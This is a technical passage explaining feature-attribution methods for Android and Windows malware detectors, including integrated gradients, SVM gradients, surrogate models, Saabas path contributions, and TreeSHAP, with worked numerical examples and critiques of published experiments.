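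In a nonlinear model, the slopes describe the score only near the app, so their products with the features need not add up to the difference between the app's score and that of an empty app. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives the feature no credit, although the feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

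### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by collecting the slopes along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input. Integrated gradients are defined as

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average slope along that line. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In general, the contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ if $f$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere on the line. In practice, programs average the gradient at a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20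 and 300.

In a linear model the slope is $w_i$ at every point, so the average slope is also $w_i$, and $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. With a baseline of zeros, this equals weight times feature, as Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) note in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*. With the background mean as the baseline, it equals the centred form. The methods therefore give different contributions only for nonlinear detectors.

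Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it gets the full contribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Shapley values give each of them 0.5. Both methods' contributions add up to 1, the change in the function's output, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one method over the other seems somewhat subjective.

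### An SVM with a Gaussian kernel

The nonlinear SVM in the Android experiments compares a new file with stored training files, the support vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Its score is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i K_i, \qquad K_i = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - z_i \rVert^2}$$

The Gaussian kernel $K_i$, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is 1 if the two files have identical features and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Malicious support vectors have a positive $\alpha_i$ and benign ones a negative $\alpha_i$. The derivative of the exponent with respect to feature $j$ is $-2\gamma(x_j - z_{ij})$, so

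$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = 2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i K_i\,(z_{ij} - x_j)$$

With 0/1 features, if the app has feature $j$, the bracket is 0 for every support vector that also has it and −1 for every one that lacks it. Support vectors that share the feature therefore don't directly affect its contribution $v_j$. The contribution is positive when the benign support vectors that lack the feature outweigh the malicious ones that lack it, with those most similar to the app counting most.

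Suppose an SVM has $\gamma = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and two support vectors. One is malicious, with $S = B = 1$ and no icon ($\alpha = 1$). The other is benign and has only the icon ($\alpha = -1$). The example app differs from the malicious file in one feature and from the benign one in two, so the kernel values are $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and $e^{-1} = 0.37$, and the score is 0.24. Only the benign file lacks $S$ and $B$, so each contributes $+0.37$. Only the malicious file lacks the icon, so $L$ contributes $-0.61$. The contributions sum to 0.13, but the app's score exceeds that of an empty app by 0.48.

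A file that resembles none of the support vectors has kernel values near zero, so its slopes are tiny. Baehrens and colleagues show that slopes in such regions can point away from the correct class. Tiny slopes are therefore a warning, but dividing by $\lVert v \rVert_1$ hides it, because the percentages for such a file are as large as those for any other.

### Why trees have no useful gradient

A decision tree's output is constant until a feature crosses a cut-off, and then it jumps. With a cut-off of 0.5 for $S$ and $B$, the example tree's output stays at 0.9 if either feature falls from 1 to 0.99. All slopes are therefore 0, for this app and every other. Averaging trees in a forest or adding them in a boosted model produces more and smaller steps, but each step is still flat.

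Integrated gradients don't help, because the method needs a continuous function and a tree's output jumps. On the line from an empty app to the example app, the tree's output is 0.1 over the first half and 0.9 over the second. The slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so the integral is 0 for every feature and misses the entire rise of 0.8. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the method so that jumps receive credit too, mainly for use on loan decisions by boosted trees. This is harder to apply to Drebin features because, if all cut-offs lie halfway between 0 and 1, the line crosses them all at the same point, and another rule has to divide one large jump among the features.

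### Explaining a stand-in

For random forests, Melis and colleagues took a route close to that of Baehrens and colleagues. They ran the forest on its training apps, replaced the true labels with the forest's verdicts, trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on the relabelled apps, and applied gradient times input to this SVM. A model that imitates another in this way is a *surrogate*. (The widely used method LIME instead fits a new, simple surrogate around each file.)

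Relabelling discards the forest's scores. In the example, the tree's threshold is 0.6, so the outputs 0.1 and 0.5 both become "benign", and only apps with $S = B = 1$ count as malicious. A linear SVM that must fit all 100 relabelled apps without error is simple enough to work out by hand:

$$\hat f = 2S + 2B - 3$$

The surrogate model reproduces the tree's classification of every app and gives equal contributions to requesting the SMS permission ($S$) and starting at boot ($B$). But in the tree, $S$ alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, while $B$ alone doesn't change it.

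Swapping the roles of $S$ and $B$ gives a second tree, in which only starting at boot has an effect by itself. This tree also flags exactly the apps with both features, so it yields the same relabelled apps, surrogate and contributions. The contributions can't be right for both trees. A more flexible surrogate has the same problem, because it would be trained on the same labels for either tree.

Training the surrogate on the forest's scores would avoid this particular loss. Even a perfect copy of the scores leaves the gradient open, though. Both of these smooth functions give the tree's exact output for every possible app:

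$$0.1 + 0.4\,S + 0.4\,SB \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 + 0.4\,S + 0.4\,S^2B$$

| Contributions for the example app | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input: $S$, $B$ | 0.80, 0.40 | 1.20, 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients from zero: $S$, $B$ | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.13 |

The functions differ only at fractional values of $S$, which no app has, but the gradient depends on those values. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that when the data fill only a small part of the input space, any classifier can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has gradients close to almost any chosen target.

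### The 2018 experiment

Melis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin data. An app counted as malicious if at least five VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of five runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random for training and tested on the rest. They compared a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and a random forest of 5 to 30 trees, choosing the number of trees by cross-validation.

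They discuss three apps in detail:

| App | Linear SVM score | Forest probability | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign app | −0.17 (wrong) | 0.77 (correct) | +0.10 |
| SmsWatcher malware | +0.99 (correct) | 0.3 (wrong) | −1.43 |
| Plankton malware | +2.75 (correct) | 0.9 (correct) | +1.32 |

The first row makes sense only if each score refers to the app's true class, so that a negative score marks a mistake. If a score of 0 or more means "malware", −0.17 would be a correct verdict on the benign app. The forest's probabilities must also refer to the true class. They have a percent sign in the original, but they fit the verdicts only as fractions. The contributions follow the usual convention, with positive values for "malicious".

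For the benign app, the forest's surrogate has the same top two features as the linear SVM. Their shares in the surrogate are 25.82% for the SMS permission and −18.49% for the launcher entry, similar to those in the SVM. The two models differ more on the permission to read contacts, whose share is −4.61% in the SVM and −10.24% in the surrogate. Melis and colleagues conclude that SMS use counts as evidence of malware in both models, but that the forest has enough benign evidence to outweigh it.

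The linear SVM gives equally large shares to three component names in the SmsWatcher app, including SMSForwarder. Melis and colleagues report that the forest doesn't associate these components with malware. The surrogate's largest contributions are 14.04% for the SMS permission and −13.65% for the launcher entry, which nearly cancel. Only about two malicious apps in the data contain these component names, so the forest had very few examples to learn from. Because the forest classifies this app as benign, a surrogate that approximates it well shouldn't treat the names as evidence of malware either.

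For the Plankton app, both models spread the contributions over many features, and each contribution is small. The surrogate's largest is −2.75%, again for the launcher entry, followed by positive contributions for installing shortcuts (2.19%) and reading the Wi-Fi state (1.81%). Starting at boot contributes 1.51%.

The top five features by average contribution in each of 17 groups (benign apps, malware and the 15 largest families) included only 44 different features. Requested permissions and suspicious API calls stood out among the feature sets, and the families differed in how they communicate, what data they take and which components or addresses they contain. The averages looked similar for all three detectors. Melis and colleagues inferred that the patterns depend more on the training data than on the learning algorithm, and that the same changes to an app would therefore evade all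 three.

This inference is weak for the forest. The forest's averages come from a surrogate, an SVM with an RBF kernel, which is the same type of model as the second detector. A forest also usually reproduces the labels of its own training files almost perfectly, so relabelling those files may change very few labels. The surrogate would then be trained on nearly the same labels as the second detector, and the two SVMs would be nearly identical whatever the forest had learned. Melis and colleagues don't report how many labels changed. Fresh apps would have been a better choice, because a forest makes its own mistakes on apps it wasn't trained on. Baehrens and colleagues note that the classifier can label as much new data as the surrogate needs.

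### How well did the surrogate match the forest?

The surrogate agreed with the forest on more than 99% of the test apps on average. About 95.6% of all apps in the data are benign, so a model that always predicted "benign" would agree with the forest on close to 96% of apps if the forest was reasonably accurate. The surrogate did much better than this baseline, disagreeing with the forest on under 1% of apps rather than over 4%.

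The remaining 1% could still matter. Each test set had 66,944 apps, of which around 2,960 were malicious, and 99% agreement allows about 670 disagreements. If the forest flagged roughly as many apps as were malicious and all the disagreements fell on those, the surrogate would contradict the forest on more than a fifth of the apps that an analyst would want explained. The true figure may be far lower. Reporting agreement separately for flagged apps would have shown what it was.

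A surrogate that matches the forest's labels may still not match its scores. The forest gives the first of the three apps a slightly higher probability of being benign (0.77) than the SmsWatcher app (0.70). The surrogate also classifies both as benign, but with margins of 0.10 and 1.43, which put the first app very close to the boundary and SmsWatcher far from it.

Choosing the surrogate that best matches the original model can make the explanation worse. Baehrens and colleagues imitated an SVM on a two-feature toy problem with Parzen windows of three widths. The width with the best fit, 0.00069, gave zero vectors everywhere except along the class boundary. A width of 0.1 also gave vectors pointing towards the other class at points further from the boundary, which they considered more useful. At a width of 1.0, some vectors pointed the wrong way. The explanation therefore depends partly on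 the width the analyst chooses, not only on the detector.

Melis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that nonlinear SVMs may approximate random forests reliably, but they add that the effect of different surrogates on the explanations still needed investigation.

Later studies of other kinds of model justify the caution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a text. It measured how well one model's confidence predicts another's, and how well the effect of deleting each sentence on one model predicts the effect on another. The median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. Part of the agreement on confidence came from the models giving the same answers. For one pair, the $r^2$ for confidence was 0.66 over all questions, but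 0.42 for "true" questions alone and 0.35 for "false" ones. The large benign majority inflates agreement between malware detectors in much the same way.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined linear surrogates of neural networks trained for regression. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed its accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The same could happen with a forest, because its advantage over an SVM may come from a small share of files.

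A direct test would compare the surrogate's feature contributions with those of the original model. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls the similarity between them "internal fidelity". But the test requires contributions computed from the forest itself, and an analyst who has those no longer needs the surrogate.

### Slopes from the tree's own splits

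Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, estimates gradients without a second model. At each split on the input's path, the method subtracts the mean output on the low side, $\mu_{\text{low}}$, from that on the high side, $\mu_{\text{high}}$, and divides by half the node's width $u - l$ along the tested feature:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})}{u - l}$$

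If the path tests a feature several times, only the deepest split counts. A feature that the path never tests gets 0. In the example tree, means are taken over the 100 background apps. The 20 apps that request the SMS permission have a mean output of 0.7, and the other 80 have a mean of 0.1, so the estimated slope for $S$ is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The slope for $B$ is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.8$, and the slope for $L$ is 0.

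The factor of 2 is there because the midpoints of a node's two halves lie half a width apart. A 0/1 feature's two values are a full width apart, so the plain differences of 0.6 and 0.4 describe the step better. Wycoff designed the method for trees that approximate a smooth function, and proved that the estimates approach the true slopes as the data grow and the tree splits more finely along every feature. The measured quantities in Windows files fit that setting better than Drebin's strings do, but a boosted tree with 64 leaves has only 63 splits for EMBER's 2,568 features. Still, all the numbers in the estimate come from the detector's own nodes, which is not true of any surrogate.

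## Path contributions: crediting each split in a tree

We can also divide up a tree's score using its node means, without slopes. In the example tree, the mean output over all 100 background apps is 0.22. It is 0.70 over the 20 apps that request the SMS permission, and 0.90 over the 10 of those that also start at boot. The example app passes through these three nodes and gets an output of 0.90. Testing $S$ raises the mean by 0.48 and testing $B$ raises it by another 0.20, and these increases are the two features' contributions. The tree never tests the launcher icon, so $L$ gets 0.

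According to the documentation of the open-source package *tree explainer*, Kuz'min and colleagues introduced this method for regression in 2011, and Palczewska and colleagues extended it to classification in 2013. Ando Saabas found it independently, described it in the 2014 blog post *Interpreting random forests*, and later released the Python library treeinterpreter. Many papers therefore use the term "Saabas values".

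### The calculation

Let $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_D$ be the nodes that a file passes through, from the root to a leaf, and let $v(t)$ be the mean output of the training files that reach node $t$. The path contribution of feature $i$ in one tree is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{d:\; t_{d-1} \text{ tests } i} \bigl[v(t_d) - v(t_{d-1})\bigr]$$

If the path tests a feature several times, its changes add up. In the sum over all features, every mean between the root and the leaf appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

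$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(t_D) - v(t_0) = f(x) - v(t_0)$$

So additivity holds, with the training set as the background. For a random forest, the program averages the contributions over the trees, and the baseline is the average of the root means. For boosted trees, it sums the contributions, scaled by the learning rate, and the result is in log-odds.

The method adds little computation because the detector already follows a path down every tree to compute the score. Once the node means are stored, an explanation takes one subtraction per test on those paths. If the 500 trees in Joyce and colleagues' LightGBM detector were perfectly balanced, each path would have six tests, and an explanation would take 3,000 subtractions.

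The baseline comes with the model, so the analyst doesn't choose it. A forest trained on data with 4% malware starts from about 0.04, while one trained on equal numbers of both classes starts from about 0.5. To use a different background, the analyst can send that background's files through the trees and recompute the mean at each node, as the example does with its 100 apps. Some nodes may then receive no files and have no mean.

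*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that a decision tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression whose inputs are the tree's splits. As in the linear method, a feature's path contribution is weight times input in this regression, added up over all splits that test the feature. For a split that sends $N_L$ training files left and $N_R$ right, the input is $\sqrt{N_R/N_L}$ for a file that goes left, $-\sqrt{N_L/N_R}$ for one that goes right, and 0 for one that never reaches the split. If apps with $S = 1$ go left, the example app's input for the split on $S$ is $\sqrt{80/20} = 2$, and the regression weight is 0.24, which gives a contribution of 0.48. For the split on $B$, the input is 1 and the weight is 0.20, which gives 0.20.

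In a linear detector, a string contributes the same amount to every app that contains it, but in a tree its contribution can vary between those apps. A reader of Saabas's post compared two houses that differed only in living area and found that a price model gave them different contributions for all the other features too. The number of rooms, for example, contributed −96 for one house and −44 for the other. Saabas replied that changing a feature near the root can send an input down a branch that tests quite different features.

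Absent features can also contribute. An app without the SMS permission moves from a node with mean 0.22 to one with mean 0.10, so $S$ contributes −0.12. Drebin's vectors are nearly all zeros, so most tests on a typical path will be for strings that the app doesn't contain. These missing strings may make up most of the explanation of a forest trained on such vectors.

### One function, two trees

The example detector can be rewritten as a tree that tests $B$ first and then $S$ on both branches. It gives every app the same output as before. The 18 background apps that start at boot have a mean output of 0.544, so the example app's path now runs from 0.22 to 0.544 to 0.90. This table gives the contributions of $S$ and $B$ in both trees for every kind of app:

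| $S$ | $B$ | Output | $S$-first tree: $S$, $B$ | $B$-first tree: $S$, $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.480, +0.200 | +0.356, +0.324 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.480, −0.200 | +0.351, −0.071 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.120, 0 | −0.444, +0.324 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.120, 0 | −0.049, −0.071 |

For the example app, the contribution of $S$ is more than twice that of $B$ in one tree and only slightly larger in the other. The difference is worse for an app that starts at boot but doesn't request the SMS permission. Without that permission, the output is 0.1 whether or not the app starts at boot. The contribution of $B$ is zero in the $S$-first tree but +0.324 in the $B$-first tree, where the contribution of $S$ is lower by the same amount.

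Path contributions therefore depend on how a tree is written as well as on what it computes, so they lack the property usually called implementation invariance. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that one variant of TreeSHAP, a later method that computes Shapley values for trees, also lacks it. An analyst who asks why a file got its score rarely cares about the order in which the program made its comparisons, and a slightly different training sample could have reversed that order. One could still defend the dependence on the grounds that the contributions follow the steps the program takes.

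### When a feature matters more and gets less

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) raised the related objection that a feature's contribution can fall when a model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

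Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. It tests fever first, so the path of a patient with both runs from 20 to 40 to 80. Fever gets +20 and cough gets +40. Model B adds 10 to the output of every patient with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the training algorithm tests it first, and the path runs from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough gets +25 and fever gets +40. Cough's contribution has dropped from 40 to 25, below fever's, even though cough affects the output more than it did in Model A.

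Lundberg and colleagues call a method consistent if this can't happen. They propose using Shapley values, which average over all orders of the features, whereas a path uses only one. TreeSHAP computes these values exactly. They also showed Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path method does. The survey is evidence of what people find natural in a tree with two features, but it provides little evidence about explanations of 500 trees.

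In a tree that requires several conditions at once, the last test gets most of the credit. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if four independent features are all present, and each is present in half of all files. The node means along the path to that output are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the contributions are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, although the four features play identical roles. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) find this especially troubling because training picks the most informative features first, and these get the least credit.

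A feature can also get more credit when the tree tests it early. In the malware example, $S$ gets 0.480 if the tree tests it first and 0.356 if it tests it second. Apps that request the SMS permission also tend to start at boot, so the mean for $S = 1$ already includes part of the effect of $B$. The feature tested earlier can therefore get some of a later feature's credit when the two are correlated, but it loses credit when they are independent and only matter together.

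Saabas addressed features that matter only together in a follow-up post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016). In the post's example, a tree needs two features to make a prediction, and knowing only one leaves the mean at 0.5. The feature at the root therefore gets 0 and the other gets all the credit. The post instead credits each change to the set of all features tested so far, and treeinterpreter has offered these joint contributions since version 0.2. This corrects the misleading zero, but the contributions still depend on the order of the splits. In the malware example, the $S$-first tree gives +0.48 to $S$ alone and +0.20 to the pair, while the $B$-first tree gives +0.324 to $B$ alone and +0.356 to the pair. A forest with long paths would also produce far more sets than an analyst could read.

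### Averaging over many trees

Real detectors contain hundreds of trees, which test features in different orders. If half of a forest's trees were $S$-first and half $B$-first, the example app would get +0.418 for $S$ and +0.262 for $B$, the average over both orders. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) prove that path contributions equal Shapley values for a forest with infinitely many trees, if all features are 0 or 1 and every tree picks its splits completely at random until it has tested every feature. Each path then tests the features in a random order, and all orders occur equally often.

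Practical forests meet none of these conditions except sometimes the one about 0/1 features. At each split, the algorithm draws a random subset of features and uses the best one in it. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give a third of all features, or the square root of their number, as typical subset sizes. For EMBER's 2,568 features, that means 856 or about 51 features compete at every split. The effect is easy to calculate for the example if the launcher icon carries no information and we ignore the resampling. $S$ separates high from low outputs better than $B$ does, so it wins whenever both are in the subset:

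| Features competing per split | Trees testing $S$ before $B$ | $S$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +0.418 | +0.262 |
| 2 | 2/3 | +0.439 | +0.241 |
| 3 | all | +0.480 | +0.200 |

More trees don't help in the last row, because they all test features in the same order. Boosted trees often choose each split from all the features, though later trees fit different errors and may start with different features. A path also can't test all of Drebin's 545,000 features. Each split on it must send at least one training app down the other branch, so a path in a tree trained on 60,000 apps must have fewer than 60,000 tests.

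Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared path contributions with Shapley values on 164 public classification datasets. The two were very highly correlated for both random forests and XGBoost, and path contributions took orders of magnitude less computation. Loecher and Qi also retrained models on random subsets of features and checked how well the total importance of a subset predicted the new model's error. The two methods predicted it almost equally well.

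These results are more reassuring about global rankings than about single files. Loecher and Qi calculated one correlation per feature across all the cases in a dataset, and a correlation doesn't change if one method gives a feature half as much credit as the other in every case. In Model A, path contributions and Shapley values have a correlation of 0.89 for fever and 0.95 for cough over the four kinds of patient. Yet for the patient with both symptoms, path contributions give cough twice as much credit as fever, while Shapley values give them equal credit. An analyst compares features within one file, and the order of the tests distorts that comparison.

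### The same walk with impurity

Forest software usually reports a global ranking called mean decrease in impurity. Impurity measures how mixed the classes in a node are, and is 0 if all its files belong to the same class. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from the splits that test it, weighted by the share of files that reach each split. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, turn this into a measure for single files. They follow the file's path as Saabas does, but record the drop in impurity at each step instead of the change in output:

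$$\text{Imp}_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{d:\; t_{d-1} \text{ tests } i} \bigl[H(t_{d-1}) - H(t_d)\bigr]$$

Here $H$ is the impurity, for example the entropy in bits. Averaged over the training files, these values give exactly the global importance.

However, a positive value in this measure means that a test made the forest more certain about a file, not that it pushed the score towards "malicious". The measure therefore can't replace contributions. Suppose that the example tree's outputs are shares of malware. The entropy along the app's path is then 0.76 at the root, 0.88 after $S$ and 0.47 after $B$, so $S$ gets −0.12 and $B$ gets +0.41. The SMS permission has a negative value even though it raised the share of malware from 22% to 70%, because 70% is closer to an even mix.

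Sutera and colleagues prove that these values, too, are Shapley values for infinitely many completely random trees, given unlimited data and categorical features. The values divide up the reduction in uncertainty about the class. When trees choose splits by comparing features, the values still add up to that reduction and irrelevant features still get 0, but consistency fails. In one of their examples, a feature carries more information about outcome $Y_1$ than about $Y_2$, whether or not the other feature is known. But it gets 0.091 in the tree for $Y_1$, which tests it first, and 0.243 in the tree for $Y_2$, which tests it second.

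Impurity-based rankings also favour features with many distinct values, because more possible cut-offs mean more chances that a split will reduce impurity by luck. Loecher and Qi note that path contributions and Shapley values share this bias. It makes contributions a poorer guide to which features indicate malware, but it doesn't make them wrong about the score, because the detector does use the features it split on by luck.

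Local MDI+, the method of Liang and colleagues, is meant to reduce such biases. It adds the raw features to the regression on a tree's splits and refits the weights with a penalty on large ones. On twelve datasets, models restricted to the features it selected performed 10% better on average than models restricted to features chosen by competing methods, and its rankings changed less when the forest was retrained with a different random seed. But its contributions add up to the output of the new regression, so it is another surrogate for an analyst who wants to know why the installed detector flagged a file.

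Plain path contributions remain available in several tools, including the ELI5 library and the R package *tree.interpreter* on R-universe, which also derives impurity-based importance from them. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the treeinterpreter repository was created in August 2015 and last updated in July 2023. The library was about three years old when Melis and colleagues trained an SVM to stand in for their random forest. They could have used the forest's own node means to check directly whether names such as SMSForwarder raised the forest's output for the SmsWatcher app.

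## Shapley values computed exactly for trees

Path contributions are calculated by revealing a file's features in the order the tree tests them, while Shapley values average over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a group's profit among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them into SHAP, which treats features as the members and the model's output as the profit.

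### The formula and its axioms

Write $v(T)$ for the detector's output when only the features in the set $T$ are known. The rule that produces $v$ is the *value function*. With $d$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets $T$ that don't contain $i$. The term in brackets is the change in output when $i$ is added to the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$. With three features, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each of the two single-feature sets gets 1/6, and the set of both other features gets 1/3.

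*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies together. Efficiency is another name for additivity, with the model's output when no features are known as the baseline score. Symmetry gives equal contributions to two features that are interchangeable. The null-player axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes $v$, such as the launcher icon in the example tree. Linearity means that the contributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of each model's contributions, so a program can explain an ensemble one tree at a time. Lundberg and colleagues derive the same formula from a different list of properties, including consistency, which path contributions lack.

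The axioms fix how to divide the output once $v$ is given, but they don't say what $v$ should be.

Applying the formula directly takes a lot of computation. Each feature needs $2^{d-1}$ sets $T$, which is 512 for ten features. For the 2,568 features of the current EMBER format, the number has 773 digits. Sampling some of the orders gives a noisy approximation. For a kidney-disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling precisely enough for their experiments would have taken almost two days of processor time.

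### Two rules for unknown features

A tree can't skip a test on an unknown feature, so the value function needs a rule for handling that test. Two such rules are standard.

The *path-dependent* rule sends the file down both branches when it meets a test on an unknown feature, and weights each branch by the share of training files that took it. The tree stores these counts, so no other data are needed. The *interventional* rule takes the unknown features from a background file, runs the completed file through the tree, and averages the outputs over all background files. (A third rule, the conditional one, predicts the unknown features from the known ones.)

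Take the example tree, which tests $S$ first, with the 100 background apps also serving as its training files. The two rules disagree about one set:

| Known features | Path-dependent $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $S$ | 0.70 | 0.572 |
| $B$ | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| $S$ and $B$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If only $S$ is known, the file reaches the test on $B$, but the value of $B$ is unknown. Half of the training apps at that node start at boot, so the path-dependent rule gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. The interventional rule uses the values of $B$ in all 100 apps, 18 of which start at boot, and gives $0.18 \times 0.9 + 0.82 \times 0.5 = 0.572$.

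The launcher icon is a null player, which leaves two orders for $S$ and $B$. The path-dependent contributions are

$$\phi_S = \tfrac12(0.70 - 0.22) + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.26) = 0.56, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(0.26-0.22) + \tfrac12(0.90-0.70) = 0.12$$

The same calculation with the interventional column gives $S$ +0.496 and $B$ +0.184. Both pairs sum to 0.68, as additivity requires.

### TreeSHAP, step by step

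TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, computes the path-dependent values without listing the sets. It relies on the linearity and null-player axioms. Because of linearity, it can treat each leaf as a separate model that outputs the leaf's value if the file reaches it and 0 otherwise, then add up the resulting Shapley values. Features that the path to a leaf doesn't test are null players in that leaf's model, and leaving them out doesn't change the other features' Shapley values. The calculation for each leaf therefore involves only the features on its path, and there are at most $D$ of these, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, however many features the detector has.

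The program walks down every branch, including those that the file doesn't take, because a file with unknown features could end up there. For each feature on the current path it stores two numbers:

- $z$ is the share of training files at the node that continued down this branch. It applies when the feature is unknown.
- $o$ is 1 if the file being explained would continue down this branch, and 0 if not. It applies when the feature is known.

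For a given set of known features, the weight that reaches the leaf is the product of $o$ over the known features and $z$ over the unknown ones. A path with $D$ features still has $2^D$ such sets. But the Shapley formula weights a set only by its size, so the program can keep one running total for each size rather than one for each set. Write $w_s$ for the total over sets of size $s$, with the Shapley weights already included. It starts with $w_0 = 1$, and when the path reaches its $k$-th feature, the update is

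$$w_s \;\leftarrow\; \frac{k-s}{k+1}\,z\,w_s \;+\; \frac{s}{k+1}\,o\,w_{s-1}$$

The first term covers the sets that leave the new feature unknown, and the second covers the sets formed by adding it to a set with one fewer feature. The two fractions correct the Shapley weights for the longer path. Lundberg and colleagues call this step EXTEND and its exact reverse UNWIND.

At the leaf, for each feature on the path, the program unwinds that feature, adds up the remaining totals, and multiplies the sum by the feature's $(o - z)$ and by the leaf's value.

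On the way to the 0.9 leaf of the example tree, $S$ has $z = 0.2$ and $o = 1$, and the totals become 0.1 and 0.5. Then $B$, with $z = 0.5$ and $o = 1$, changes them to 0.033, 0.117 and 0.333. Unwinding $S$ leaves 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 0.75, so $S$ gets $0.75 \times (1 - 0.2) \times 0.9 = 0.54$ from this leaf. Unwinding $B$ instead leaves 0.1 and 0.5, so $B$ gets $0.6 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 0.9 = 0.27$. These are the amounts from all three leaves:

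| Leaf | Value | To $S$ | To $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 1$, $B = 1$ | 0.9 | +0.54 | +0.27 |
| $S = 1$, $B = 0$ | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| $S = 0$ | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Sum | | +0.56 | +0.12 |

An app never reaches most of the leaves that contribute to its Shapley values. TreeSHAP has to visit the whole tree, while computing path contributions requires only the path the app follows through each tree.

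Trees for Windows files often test the same numeric feature several times on one path, for example whether a file's entropy is above 5 and later whether it is below 7. Because both tests use one feature, they must be treated as known or unknown together. When the program reaches a feature that is already on the path, it unwinds the old entry, multiplies the old $z$ and $o$ by the new ones, and extends the path with the products. If 60% of the training files passed the first test and half of those passed the second, $z$ becomes 0.3. The new $o$ is 1 only if the file being explained passes both tests. A 0/1 feature doesn't need this step, since testing it again on the same path could not separate any files.

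An EXTEND or UNWIND touches at most $D + 1$ totals, and a leaf needs one UNWIND for each feature on its path, so each leaf takes on the order of $D^2$ operations. With $L$ leaves per tree and $T$ trees, explaining a prediction takes on the order of $TLD^2$ operations, compared with $TLd\,2^d$ for the direct formula. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. They checked the code against the slow direct method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

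### The interventional version

The interventional algorithm compares the file with one background file at a time. If both files take the same branch at a node, the feature makes no difference there and the algorithm follows that branch. If they take different branches, the algorithm explores both, recording that the file's branch requires the feature to be known and the background file's branch requires it to be unknown. Later tests of that feature on the same path follow the file if the feature is recorded as known, and the background file if it is recorded as unknown.

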